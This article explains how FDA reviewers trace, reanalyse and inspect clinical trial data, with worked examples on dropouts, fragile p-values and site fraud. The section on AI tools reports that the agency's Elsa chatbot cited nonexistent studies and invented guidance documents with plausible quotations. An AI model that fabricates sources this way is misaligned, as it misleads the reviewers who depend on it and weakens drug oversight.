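| SDTM adverse event file (AE) | USUBJID = HRT-012-1047; AESEQ = 3; AETERM = HEART ATTACK; AEDECOD = Myocardial infarction; AESTDTC = 2025-09-14; AESER = Y; AESHOSP = Y |
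| SDTM committee file (XA) | USUBJID = HRT-012-1047; XASEQ = 1; linked adverse event = 3; decision = heart attack confirmed; date = 2025-09-14 |
| ADaM time-to-event file (ADTTE) | USUBJID = HRT-012-1047; TRT01P = Placebo; STARTDT = 2025-03-03; ADT = 2025-09-14; AVAL = 196; CNSR = 0; SRCDOM = XA; SRCSEQ = 1 |
| Results table | Placebo patients with an event: 240 (12.0%) |

The first step is mostly converting the trial's records into standard codes and terms. Each patient has a unique identifier, USUBJID, that stays the same in every file. If a patient's heart attack is her third adverse event, its AESEQ value is 3. AETERM keeps the nurse's original wording, and a medical coder adds the matching term from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical events, so that "MI" and "heart attack" count as the same event.

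The committee file records the results of *adjudication*, in which a group of doctors who do not know which treatment she received reads her hospital records and decides whether she had a heart attack. CDISC has no standard file for these decisions, so the invented company has made its own, named XA. The FDA advises companies to discuss such arrangements with the reviewing division and describe them in the reviewer's guide.

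The analysis begins with the time-to-event record, which combines the treatment group and start date from the demographics file with the event date from the committee file. If a patient's start date, March 3, is day 1, an event on September 14 falls on day 196, so her AVAL (analysis value) is 196. CNSR, the *censoring* flag, is 0 if the event happened. If a patient has no event, her CNSR is 1 and her AVAL is the last day she was known to be free of events. The company's program counts 240 placebo rows with a CNSR of 0 and divides by 2,000.

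A reviewer who doubts the 240 can work backward:

1. She reads the company's program to see which file and which filters produced the number, and applies the filters herself. She should get 240 rows.
2. She picks patient 1047 and checks the define file for the rule that turned two dates into 196 days.
3. SRCDOM and SRCSEQ, the source columns, lead her to the committee's decision, and the link there leads to the third adverse event in the AE file.
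4. On the annotated form she finds the question that supplied the date.
5. She asks the company for patient 1047's own form, since it did not come with the application.

The FDA calls this property *traceability*. It is weaker where the trial database is converted to SDTM, because the agency asks for the programs that build the ADaM files but not for those that did this conversion. For that step, the reviewer has to rely on the annotated form, the define file and the company's explanations. The hospital chart, a step further back, stays at the site, where only an inspector is likely to read it.

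### What standard files make possible

Every adverse event file has the same columns, so an FDA programmer can write one program that lists serious events by treatment group and run it unchanged on the next company's data. Before the standards, a reviewer might find the same information under a different name in every application. The agency can also use the files to choose which trial sites to inspect, by looking for unusual patterns of protocol violations.

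The other large benefit of a standard format is that it makes trials easier to combine. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 800 people has a 55% chance of including at least one case, and three such trials together have a 91% chance. Reviewers can combine trials quickly if the columns match and each patient keeps the same identifier throughout. Without that identifier, someone who finished a trial and then joined its follow-up study would count as two people.

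Two trials can both record "disease progression" in the same column but define it differently, so CDISC has written supplements for particular medical fields. The FDA supports 24 of them, including one for Duchenne. The standard also keeps changing. According to Cytel's *SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0* (2026), CDISC released a new version of SDTM for public comment in February 2026 and planned to finish it later that year. The FDA also overrides some of CDISC's rules. For example, it wants the treatment column left blank for people who fail screening, and it acknowledges that this contradicts CDISC's manual.

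### Where the files mislead

Some failures are clerical. Suppose the company's committee file lists the patient as HRT-12-1047, without the zero. A person would recognize the same patient, but the program would find no match, treat her as free of events and report 239 placebo events. The FDA has received applications in which stray zeros similarly kept software from matching a patient's records. It also complains that companies frequently mark an adverse event as serious without giving the reason, such as a death or a hospital stay, even when the site had recorded it.

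Older trials cause more serious problems because companies sometimes convert their data to the standard years later. If a company separately converts its collected data to SDTM and its old analysis files to ADaM, both sets look correct. But the ADaM files did not come from the SDTM files, so a reviewer may be unable to rebuild the ADaM files from them. The FDA describes traceability as "one of the most problematic issues" in any data conversion. It recommends that companies submit a conversion plan and a report on any problems they had, and it may also ask for the original files.

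Other failures involve judgment. Suppose patient 1047 had stopped taking her tablets on August 1, and the company's analysis counted only events within 30 days of the last dose. Her time-to-event record would end on August 31, with AVAL = 182 and CNSR = 1, and the placebo count would again be 239. Neither SDTM file would change. Both versions of the record are valid ADaM, so conformance-checking software would accept either. If people on the real drug tended to stop taking it shortly before a heart attack, a rule like this could hide much of the harm.

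The define file should disclose the rule, and a reviewer who disagrees with it can recalculate from the SDTM files. The risk is greatest when she starts from the ADaM files for convenience, because the company has already made the choice there.

Some information never reaches the submitted files. The site may not have reported an event, or the form may have had no question about it. A company converting old data to SDTM may also find that some answers don't fit any column. If it leaves them out, it should mark the omission on the annotated form and explain it in the reviewer's guide, but the FDA depends on the company to do so.

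SDTM files also normally hold only the final value of each entry. If the committee first decided that patient 1047 did not have a heart attack and later reversed itself, the company could send a standard file with only the second decision. The first decision would remain in the trial database's *audit trail*, the log of every change, on computers owned by the company or its contractors.

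## How FDA reviewers rerun a trial's analysis

After an application passes the gateway, the FDA assigns it to a review team. The medical reviewer, usually a physician, judges whether the drug's benefit matters to patients and outweighs the harm. The statistical reviewer judges whether the data support the benefit the company claims. Other specialists examine the drug's chemistry, the animal studies and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. They write up their findings, and the head of the reviewing division or of the office above it decides whether to approve the drug.

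The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to finish within ten months, or within six if the drug could be a major improvement on existing treatments. The agency negotiates these targets with the drug industry, whose fees pay for much of the work.

The medical and statistical reviewers refer problems to each other. If the medical reviewer doubts that some of the patients had the disease, she can ask the statistician to recalculate the result without them. In the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), Jay Siegel, who then ran a review office in the biologics center, said that clinical and statistical reviewers often spent at least half their time on an application checking whether its data were valid. His estimate predates standard data files, which have since removed some of the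 clerical work.

Siegel said that reviewers look hardest at the primary endpoint of a pivotal trial, at unblinded trials and at outcomes that depend on a doctor's opinion. They are also wary of equivalence trials, which aim to show that a new drug works about as well as an old one. Careless record-keeping tends to make two treatments look more alike, which hurts the company in an ordinary trial but helps it in an equivalence trial.

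### Reproducing the company's result

In an invented example, a company tests an eczema pill against placebo in 200 adults, 100 per group. Patients count as responders if their skin is clear or almost clear at week 16. The company reports that 50 of 94 pill patients responded (53%), compared with 35 of 100 placebo patients (35%), with a p-value of 0.011.

The statistical reviewer first tries to reproduce the company's numbers from its files. Writing her own program is safer than running the company's, which would repeat any mistake it contains. If she can't reproduce the 50 and the 35, she has to find out why before she does anything else.

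The reviewer then counts the patients in the pill group and finds 100 in the demographics file but 94 in the company's table. The company left out six who had missed more than a fifth of their doses, none of whom had responded. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps such patients, so the reviewer puts them back, which gives 50 responders out of 100 in the pill group against 35 out of 100 in the comparison group.

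The reviewer tests the difference with a two-proportion z-test. Across both groups, 85 of 200 patients responded (0.425). If the pill had no effect, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.070. The observed difference of 0.15 is 2.15 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of 0.032. The difference is still statistically significant, but six patients accounted for much of the company's margin.

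### Missing results and the tipping point

Eight pill patients and six placebo patients left the trial before week 16, so nobody knows what their skin would have looked like by then. The company used the results from each patient's last visit instead, and counted five of the eight pill dropouts and two of the six placebo dropouts as responders.

In a *tipping-point analysis*, the reviewer changes such guesses step by step until the result is no longer statistically significant. If she moves one pill patient to "no response", the count is 49 against 35 and the p-value is 0.045. If she moves two, the count is 48 against 35 and the p-value is 0.062. The result therefore tips at two patients. She can also vary the guesses for both groups at once:

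| Pill dropouts counted as responders (of 8) | No placebo dropouts respond | 2 of 6 placebo dropouts respond | 4 of 6 placebo dropouts respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.015 | **0.032** (company's guess) | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.149 | 0.250 |

The reviewer can't determine from the arithmetic which cell is closest to the truth, so she reads the case report forms of the five pill dropouts whom the company counted as responders. Suppose three of them quit because of side effects. Eczema often returns when treatment stops, so at least two of the five could easily have relapsed by week 16. If she counts every dropout as a failure, a common rule in trials of skin drugs, the p-value is 0.082. She would worry much less if the result lost statistical significance only when all the pill dropouts were assumed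 to have failed and most of the placebo dropouts to have recovered.

When the outcome is a measurement on a scale, such as blood pressure, the reviewer worsens the estimated scores of the missing drug patients by a fixed amount, δ (delta), and increases δ until the result is no longer statistically significant. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points more than placebo, with a standard error of 1.5. The result is significant as long as the advantage is above 1.96 × 1.5, or 2.94 points, so the advantage can shrink by 1.06 points before the result loses significance. If a fraction f of the drug group is missing, worsening each of those patients' scores by δ lowers the group's average benefit by f × δ. With 10% missing, δ would have to be almost 11 points, far more than the drug's whole effect. With 30% missing, about 3.5 points is enough, so the result would lose significance if the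 people who quit had lost most of the benefit, which is quite likely.

A result can cross the 0.05 threshold with little change in the evidence. With 50 responders, the eczema pill's estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) is 1.5 to 28.5. With 48 responders, the estimate is 13 points and the interval is −0.5 to 26.5. The evidence is weak in both cases, so a reviewer should conclude that the trial needs support from other evidence.

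### Sites and regions

Reviewers also compare results between trial sites. Suppose the eczema trial ran at ten sites with ten patients per group at each. At one site, nine of the ten pill patients responded and one of the ten placebo patients did. Without that site, 41 of 90 pill patients and 34 of 90 placebo patients responded, and the p-value is 0.29.

In any trial, one site has the best result and removing it shrinks the effect, so the reviewer needs to know how unusual this site's result is. If the true response rates were 50% and 35%, a given site would do at least this well about once in 1,100 times, and at least one of ten sites would do so about 1% of the time. That is a good reason to ask inspectors to visit the site, but it does not prove that anything is wrong there. If inspectors find a problem at only one site, the agency asks whether the trial's conclusion holds without that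 site's data, another FDA official told the Institute of Medicine workshop.

Differences between countries are harder to resolve, because each may reflect chance, medical practice or the patients themselves. The anti-clotting drug ticagrelor worked better than the older drug clopidogrel in a trial of more than 18,000 people, but appeared to do worse among the roughly 1,400 American participants. The maker attributed this to the higher doses of aspirin Americans took alongside the drug. It proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the American result could have been chance. The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 with a warning against combining it with high daily doses of aspirin.

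### Deaths and side effects

Siegel said that reviewers examine deaths, other serious adverse events and withdrawals due to side effects patient by patient. The trial's doctors have already recorded a cause for each event, and the medical reviewer decides whether she agrees. For example, a patient taking the pill might die in a car crash that the site records as an accident unrelated to treatment. If his form shows that he had fainted twice in the previous month, the reviewer may count the death differently.

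The reviewer also regroups events that the company listed separately. The company's table might show three pill patients with "liver enzyme increased", three with "abnormal liver test", two with "hepatitis" and one with "jaundice", compared with one or no placebo patients for each term. Each difference could be due to chance, but combined they may come to nine patients against two. The reviewer has to count a patient with two diagnoses only once, so the totals could be lower.

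Reviewers can check laboratory results, which don't depend on what a doctor called the problem. They search for patients whose blood tests show both damaged liver cells and a buildup of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, with no likely cause other than the drug. Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a liver transplant. The FDA treats even two such cases in a drug's trials as a strong warning that the drug will cause liver failure once many more people take it.

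### Questions for the company

When the team can't resolve a question from the files, it sends the company an *information request*. In the eczema trial, the reviewer would ask when the company decided to exclude patients who missed a fifth of their doses, and why it chose that cutoff. She would also ask for the case report forms of patients who dropped out for other reasons, since those did not come with the application. If the company responds with a large amount of new data or a major new analysis, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months.

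Companies don't always know why the FDA asks a question. At an October 2020 workshop, outside participants asked the agency to state the reason for each request and the division it came from, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting.

### What recalculation can and cannot find

Rerunning the analysis is useful when the company's choices affected the findings, because the reviewer can choose differently and compare the results. This can reveal that the company left out a group of patients, relied on two assumptions to get its result, or split a side effect across four lines of a table.

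Rerunning the analysis can't correct flaws in a trial's design or data collection. If the company tested the eczema pill for 16 weeks, no analysis will show whether it still works after two years. Reanalysis also can't reveal side effects that the trial sites never recorded. A site that invents patients can also invent consistent records for them. A reviewer might notice that the data look too tidy, but would need an inspection to confirm the suspicion.

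Reviewers can also choose an analysis for its result, which analysis plans exist to prevent. Reasonable calculations from the same 200 eczema patients gave p-values from 0.011 to 0.29. A reviewer who wanted the pill to fail could report only the highest, just as the company reported the lowest. The agreed plan is the natural starting point for both sides, and a reviewer who departs from it should give a reason that would hold whichever way the result moved. Such a reason exists for putting back the six excluded patients, but not for dropping a site only because its result was good.

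### What the public can read

For approved drugs, outsiders can check much of this work because the FDA posts its reviews on a public website, Drugs@FDA. Since 2007 the law has required it to do so within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For many years each specialist wrote a separate review. The agency later combined these into a single document, and more recently it introduced the *integrated review*, which has an executive summary with the decision and the reasons for it, an interdisciplinary assessment of the main issues, and a final part with the detailed analyses and any dissents.

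The FDA said the older reviews were very repetitive, and its reviewers wanted to spend less time on formatting and more on thinking about the drug. The new process gives them help from clinical data scientists and medical editors. Participants at the 2020 workshop, from medical journals, universities, patient groups and the drug industry, generally liked the clearer explanations of decisions, and their objections were mostly about lost information.

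Some said the trial summaries had become short, lacked tables and figures, and had lost detail on safety and effectiveness. The FDA replied that the new document contains the same level of detail as the old ones, and it pointed to a table that lists every trial in the review. The agency's example of that table gives each trial's design, doses, endpoints and number of patients, but has no column for results, so it does little to answer the complaint.

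Another objection was that the format records formal dissents but may leave out ordinary doubts. In the eczema example, the statistician might support approval but find the company's account of its dropouts unconvincing. Because that is not a dissent, the published review might omit it, though other researchers would want to know. Participants suggested appointing a devil's advocate to each team and publishing that person's objections. They also complained of blacked-out text in places such as the summaries of clinical studies, and said the agency should not hide information about safety or effectiveness. The FDA was still introducing the format at the time of the workshop, so later reviews may have fixed some of these problems.

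The public long had to rely on what companies chose to disclose about rejected drugs. FDA staff compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 14% of the points in the letters. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and in 13 of those cases the company issued no press release that mentioned it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this.

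In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 complete response letters. Most concerned drugs it had later approved, and some were already public. In September 2025 it took a more useful step, releasing 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promising to publish new ones soon after sending them. The letters seldom include the reviewers' tables, so outsiders can now learn that the agency found a result fragile but often can't see the recalculation behind that judgment.

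### How many reviewers are left

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare drug reviewers. By its own count, the FDA still lost a fifth of its review staff that year (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). Hiring at the drug and biologics centers rose in the last three months of 2025, but more people left than joined (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA's Drugs, Biologics Centers See Increased Hiring*).

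In June 2026 the FDA said it wanted to hire about 2,200 people and had about 600 in the pipeline. The acting head of the drug center said departures there had fallen back to their historical rate (BioSpace, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*). By the end of September the drug center had gained a net of only ten employees, and the biologics center had lost 36 (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). In November the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

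New hires at the FDA equaled 39% of the employees it had laid off, according to a count by a union of federal health workers reported in The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The count covers the whole agency and leaves out people who resigned or retired, so it gives only a rough idea of how many reviewers the FDA has replaced.

At least ten people ran the two review centers between January 2025 and May 2026, by BioSpace's count. The agency still has no permanent commissioner. On December 1, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another temporary appointment.

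The FDA's output has held up better than one would expect from these numbers. The agency issued 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, while approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in October that the agency seemed to be meeting its deadlines. One consultant warned that decisions reflect work done months earlier, so the damage may show up later.

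Decision counts also measure speed, and a team can meet its deadline by checking less. Siegel said in the 1990s that deadlines, workloads and competing priorities could significantly affect how closely reviewers examined the data. A short-staffed team will still reproduce the primary result but is more likely to skip slow, optional work, such as reading the forms of five dropouts. Nobody outside the agency would see this in the approval figures.

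### AI tools and their errors

The FDA hopes software can make up some of the shortfall. In October 2024 Robert Califf, then its commissioner, said the agency was using AI to detect cheating in applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Embraces AI to Crack Down on Dishonesty in Clinical Studies* (2024). He did not say how often the AI worked. In June 2025 the agency gave all staff a chatbot called Elsa, which ran on Anthropic's Claude model and later on Google's Gemini.

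Three FDA employees said Elsa had cited studies that don't exist and could not open many of the documents reviewers needed, according to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* quotes one employee as saying that "anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable" and reports that the FDA's head of AI acknowledged the problem. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said they had stopped using Elsa for letters to companies because it had invented FDA guidance documents, with quotations plausible enough that colleagues looked for the originals. HHS replied that all such models make things up and that the FDA had added safeguards and training.

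Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, found that some other staff considered Elsa accurate and helpful for daily tasks. Staff don't have to use it, but by December 2025 the agency said more than 70% did, according to Mendez (2025), in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*.

That month the FDA also gave employees *agentic* tools, which can carry out a task in several steps. It listed drug reviews and the validation of reviews among their uses, but told reporters that the tools were exploratory and would not make regulatory decisions, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*. The law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA Flux* (2025) called the quality controls murky and noted that the announcement prescribed no official uses.

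In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and combined more than 40 data systems into one platform, HALO, according to its announcement. Officials said that linking the two would let staff query the agency's data without uploading documents for each chat, according to *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* expects this to change how reviewers find information in company submissions. In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order cited on its website (FDA, 2026), so searches for newer documents may need that term.

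Direct access to the files should remove one cause of the early errors, since Elsa no longer has to answer without the relevant documents. It also makes the remaining errors more serious, because they are harder to notice. A reviewer can quickly discover that a cited study doesn't exist, but a summary of 400 patient narratives that leaves out one suspicious death looks the same as a complete one. It is safer to have Elsa write a program that counts the deaths, because the reviewer can read the program, rerun it and compare the total with her own. The FDA does not appear to have published error rates for Elsa's summaries or its programs.

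## Inspecting trial sites to check that the data are real

If the eczema site where nine of ten pill patients responded had invented all 20 of its patients, the statistical reviewer would still get a p-value of 0.032 with them included and 0.29 without them. Both calculations would be correct, and she couldn't tell from the files alone which result to believe.

To check that trial data are real, someone has to go to the site and look for the patients. The FDA does this through its *bioresearch monitoring program*, which dates from the late 1970s. Its inspectors visit sponsors, contract research organizations, the doctors who run trials, and *institutional review boards*, the committees that review the ethics and safety of research on people. No law requires the FDA to inspect any of them. It bases the number of visits on its staffing and on how many it managed in earlier years.

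### How the FDA chooses sites

*Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA chooses which doctors to inspect. An application for a brand-name drug can list dozens or hundreds of doctors, and the FDA usually inspects three to five of them. A software tool ranks the doctors on 23 risk attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug worked at their site, how many severe adverse events or deaths they reported, and whether anyone has complained about them. Staff then pick from the top of the list.

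The ranking favors sites that could change the trial's result. This makes sense because a doctor who invents three patients out of 4,000 can do little damage, but it also means the FDA is unlikely to inspect a small site that invents data. If one of a trial's 200 sites invents its data and the FDA visits five at random, it has a 2.5% chance of picking that site. The ranking raises that chance only if the site has many patients or reports something odd.

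The FDA can also inspect a site in response to a tip. Each year its drug center receives 600 to 800 reports of possible violations, mostly from institutional review boards, and it can send an inspector even while the trial is running.

### What an inspector compares

To check on patient 1047, an inspector at site 012 would ask for her hospital chart and compare it with the data the company submitted. The chart should show that she exists, that she met the trial's entry criteria and that doctors admitted her with a heart attack on September 14. It might also show something the company never received, such as an earlier hospital stay that nobody entered on a form.

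The inspector also checks that patients signed their consent forms before any trial procedures began, and that the drug supplies add up. If the site received 300 bottles and recorded handing out 260, the other 40 should be on the shelf or in the log of returns. This check can help expose invented patients, because a doctor who makes up patients also has to dispose of the drugs they supposedly received.

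FDA officials told the Institute of Medicine workshop that the agency had inspected 180 American sites for 37 new drugs on which it acted in 1997, and had found serious violations at three. At one, some treatment records were dated before the staff member involved had started work there. At another, the doctor had not told the sponsor that patients had died.

Since 2022 the law has explicitly allowed inspectors to use a site's or sponsor's computer systems as well as its paper records. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) says they may also view audit trails. The agency normally announces visits so that the right people and records are available, and it gives foreign sites more notice because it needs clearance from their governments. It can arrive unannounced if a warning might affect the inspection.

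More notice gives a dishonest site more time to alter its records. During the pandemic the FDA replaced some visits with remote reviews of documents, and some inspectors GAO interviewed pointed out that a site could edit or create records before sending them. The FDA completed 35 remote reviews of trial doctors in fiscal year 2021 and none in 2024.

### Form 483 and what can follow

At the end of a visit, the inspector goes through the findings with the site. If any look like significant violations, the inspector leaves a written list of them, called *Form 483*. The site doesn't have to reply, but if it answers in writing within 15 business days, the FDA generally considers the answer before deciding what to do.

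The FDA center reviewing the drug then assigns the inspection one of three classifications:

- *No action indicated*: the inspector found nothing wrong, or nothing important.
- *Voluntary action indicated*: the site broke some rules, and the FDA leaves it to correct them.
- *Official action indicated*: the violations are serious enough for the FDA to take regulatory action.

From 2012 to 2020, the drug center chose a milder classification for nearly 60% of the inspections that inspectors had recommended for official action. FDA officials told GAO that doctors sometimes find a missing record after the inspection, and that a doctor can't violate a vaguely worded protocol. Those are fair reasons, but six of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed felt that some sites were escaping accountability. Four said they had five days to write a report recommending official action, instead of the usual 30,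 and the shorter deadline is an incentive to recommend something milder.

The classification measures how badly a site broke the rules, and reviewers judge the site's data separately. Whatever the classification, they can leave out the site's patients, request more information, or request another inspection. In a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended such steps for 21% of the brand-name applications that involved inspections from 2015 to 2019. Inspections therefore affect reviews much more often than one would expect from the number of serious classifications.

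Official action against a doctor usually starts with a warning letter. If the doctor broke the rules repeatedly or deliberately, or submitted false information, the FDA can begin *disqualification*, which bars the doctor from receiving experimental drugs. In the 1990s this took two to four years because the doctor had a right to a hearing, and the doctor could keep running trials in the meantime. The FDA could move faster by negotiating a consent agreement, in which the doctor gave up research or accepted limits on it. Criminal prosecution was rare.

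Sponsors gave the FDA little help. FDA officials told the workshop about six doctors guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. The sponsors dropped the bad data, but none reported the doctors to the FDA, and the rules at the time didn't require it.

Most studies that support generic drugs fall outside these rules. The FDA can't disqualify the people who run these studies, and the regulations don't require them to follow their protocols or keep study records. By the end of 2023 the FDA had put off its proposed new rule five times.

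### How many inspections, and what they find

FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections with final classifications that year, including 609 inspections of doctors who run trial sites. The totals cover medical devices and animal drugs as well as human drugs and biological products.

| Fiscal year | Doctors inspected | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
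|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 79% | 20% | 5 (0.9%) |
| 2021 | 437 | 80% | 19% | 5 (1.1%) |
| 2022 | 504 | 81% | 17% | 9 (1.8%) |
| 2023 | 681 | 79% | 20% | 9 (1.3%) |
| 2024 | 609 | 79% | 18% | 15 (2.5%) |

In 1997 only 40% of the American doctors whose trial sites the FDA inspected had no violations, and 3.3% received the most serious classification. Trial sites may have improved since then, or the FDA may have become more lenient about minor faults. The share with serious findings has changed less, but we can't infer much from it about uninspected sites because the FDA doesn't choose sites at random.

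The FDA visits a small share of trial sites. HHS OIG estimated in a 2010 report on foreign trials that the FDA had inspected 1.9% of American sites and 0.7% of foreign ones in fiscal year 2008. The current practice of three to five visits per application would cover 3% to 5% of the sites in a 100-site trial and less than 1% of those in the largest trials.

Foreign sites supply much of the evidence but get a minority of the inspections. In brand-name applications with standardized data on their sites, about two thirds of the doctors worked abroad, but only 28% of all clinical research inspections from 2012 to early 2023 took place abroad. India had 730 of these inspections and China had 46. FDA officials told GAO that American data show how a drug works alongside the care Americans receive, and that domestic inspections use inspectors' time more efficiently. The first point is a good reason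 to include American patients in a trial, but it doesn't make the foreign records more reliable. In 1997, 17% of foreign inspections found problems that required regulatory action, compared with about 4% of domestic ones.

Inspections have recovered from the pandemic, rising from about 650 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 1,000 again in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. All ten warning letters in 2025 went to doctors running trials. In May 2025 the FDA promised more unannounced inspections of factories abroad, but not of trial sites.

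Staffing is the main constraint. The FDA had only about 100 of these inspectors when GAO studied them, and it can take up to a year before a new one is ready to work alone. GAO recommended that the agency find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors were working. In July 2025 the FDA said it couldn't give a detailed update because broader policies were under review, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

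### The invented patients in the Ketek study

Ketek was an antibiotic made by Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi-Aventis. The FDA was worried about liver damage and asked for a large safety study, so Aventis recruited about 24,000 patients through some 1,800 doctors. Anne Kirkman Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and was paid up to $400 for each.

Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for the contractor monitoring the study, visited the practice in early 2002. She told a congressional hearing in 2008 that Campbell had enrolled about 1% of the town's adults and that none had dropped out. If 3% of patients normally drop out, the chance of losing none of 400 is 0.97^400, or about five in a million. Cisneros testified that both her employer and Aventis knew there was fraud. Aventis, which submitted the study in July 2002, denied knowingly giving the FDA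 false data.

FDA inspectors went to Gadsden that October because Campbell had the highest enrollment, and they found that she had made up patients. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors also found serious violations at other sites with high enrollment.

The FDA's method of choosing sites worked here, but a monitor had already noticed the problem, and nobody acted on it until the FDA inspected the site. Campbell's patients were less than 2% of the study, so leaving them out would hardly have changed its results. The larger worry was that the same company had overseen the other 1,800 doctors. Fake patients also make a drug look safer than it is, because a forger has no reason to invent a case of liver failure. The FDA stopped relying on the study and approved Ketek in 2004 on other evidence, including reports from countries that already used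 it, although some of its reviewers objected. In 2007 the agency sent Sanofi-Aventis a warning letter about the company's oversight of the study.

### The Chinese site in the apixaban trial

Apixaban, sold as Eliquis, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer compared it with warfarin, an older drug, in a trial of 18,201 patients called ARISTOTLE. Strokes and related clots affected 212 apixaban patients and 265 warfarin patients (p = 0.01). In the apixaban group, 603 patients died, compared with 669 in the warfarin group (p = 0.047).

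While reviewing the application, the FDA learned that staff at a site in China had altered patients' records before an inspection. Its reviewers recalculated the results without the suspect Chinese data. The reduction in strokes remained, but the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence for that second result was weak even with every site included. A simple two-proportion test on the full trial gives a p-value of 0.046 for deaths, but with just two fewer deaths in the warfarin group it would be 0.052. Leaving out a site therefore didn't show that apixaban fails to prevent deaths.

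Dropping a whole site is fairer than dropping patients who quit, because patients were randomly assigned to treatments within each site, so the remaining groups are still alike. But the FDA tends to inspect sites where the drug did well, so excluding those sites will usually shrink the estimated effect even if the rest of the trial is sound.

The FDA extended its deadline and then sent a complete response letter asking how the companies had managed and checked the trial's data. It approved apixaban in December 2012 and allowed the label to claim a significant reduction in deaths. Approval was reasonable because the case for it rested on the trial's stroke results, but the claim about deaths was harder to justify.

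### The deleted records at Applied Therapeutics

Applied Therapeutics tested its drug govorestat in 47 children with classic galactosemia, a rare inherited disease in which the body can't process a sugar found in milk. The trial used standard tests to measure abilities such as speech, and staff recorded some of the tests in a web-based system run by another company. The FDA warning letter *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024) describes what inspectors found.

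On March 25, 2024, the FDA announced a visit to one of the trial's sites. Two days later, a contractor working for Applied Therapeutics deleted electronic data for all 47 children, along with the audit trails. The company said that the contractor had not consulted it, that it had recovered everything except 11 tests from a backup, and that it had PDF and paper copies of the answers. The FDA replied that it still couldn't verify the data.

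Copies of the answers can show the final scores, but only the audit trail can show whether someone changed them. The FDA did not accuse anyone of deleting the records to hide something, and a contractor may have deleted them while clearing out an old account. The timing made that explanation hard to accept without the missing logs.

The site visit also revealed a dosing error that reviewers could not have found in the submitted files. From March to June 2021, the clinics received mislabeled bottles, so children got 80% of the planned dose. Applied Therapeutics discovered this at the time and corrected it, but in its application it reported the planned doses as if the children had taken them.

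The FDA had rejected govorestat shortly before it published the letter, according to pharmaphorum's *Warning letter adds to Applied Tx run of bad news*. The records may not have been the deciding reason, because the trial had also missed its primary endpoint. The company also withdrew its European application (EMA, *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Nugalviq (govorestat)*). Cycle Pharmaceuticals (2026) has since bought the company and says there is still no approved treatment in the United States.

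An inspection of the trial sites would not have caught the problem with Tavneos, because there the change was made at the sponsor.

### What journal readers learn

Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, so it matters whether the articles mention what inspectors found. For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, and his students collected FDA inspection documents and tried to match them to published trials. This was difficult because the agency had blacked out many of the details that would identify a trial.

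Seife identified 57 trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. The trials had led to 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned the violations. Seife found no corrections or retractions that acknowledged them.

The 57 trials were the ones he could identify, so they can't show how common misconduct is. One bad site among hundreds may also make no difference to a trial's conclusion. But the authors know whether it does, and readers can't judge a problem they have never heard of. The FDA has continued to redact details, blacking out the drug's name in its published letter to Applied Therapeutics, and readers had to get the name from the trade press.

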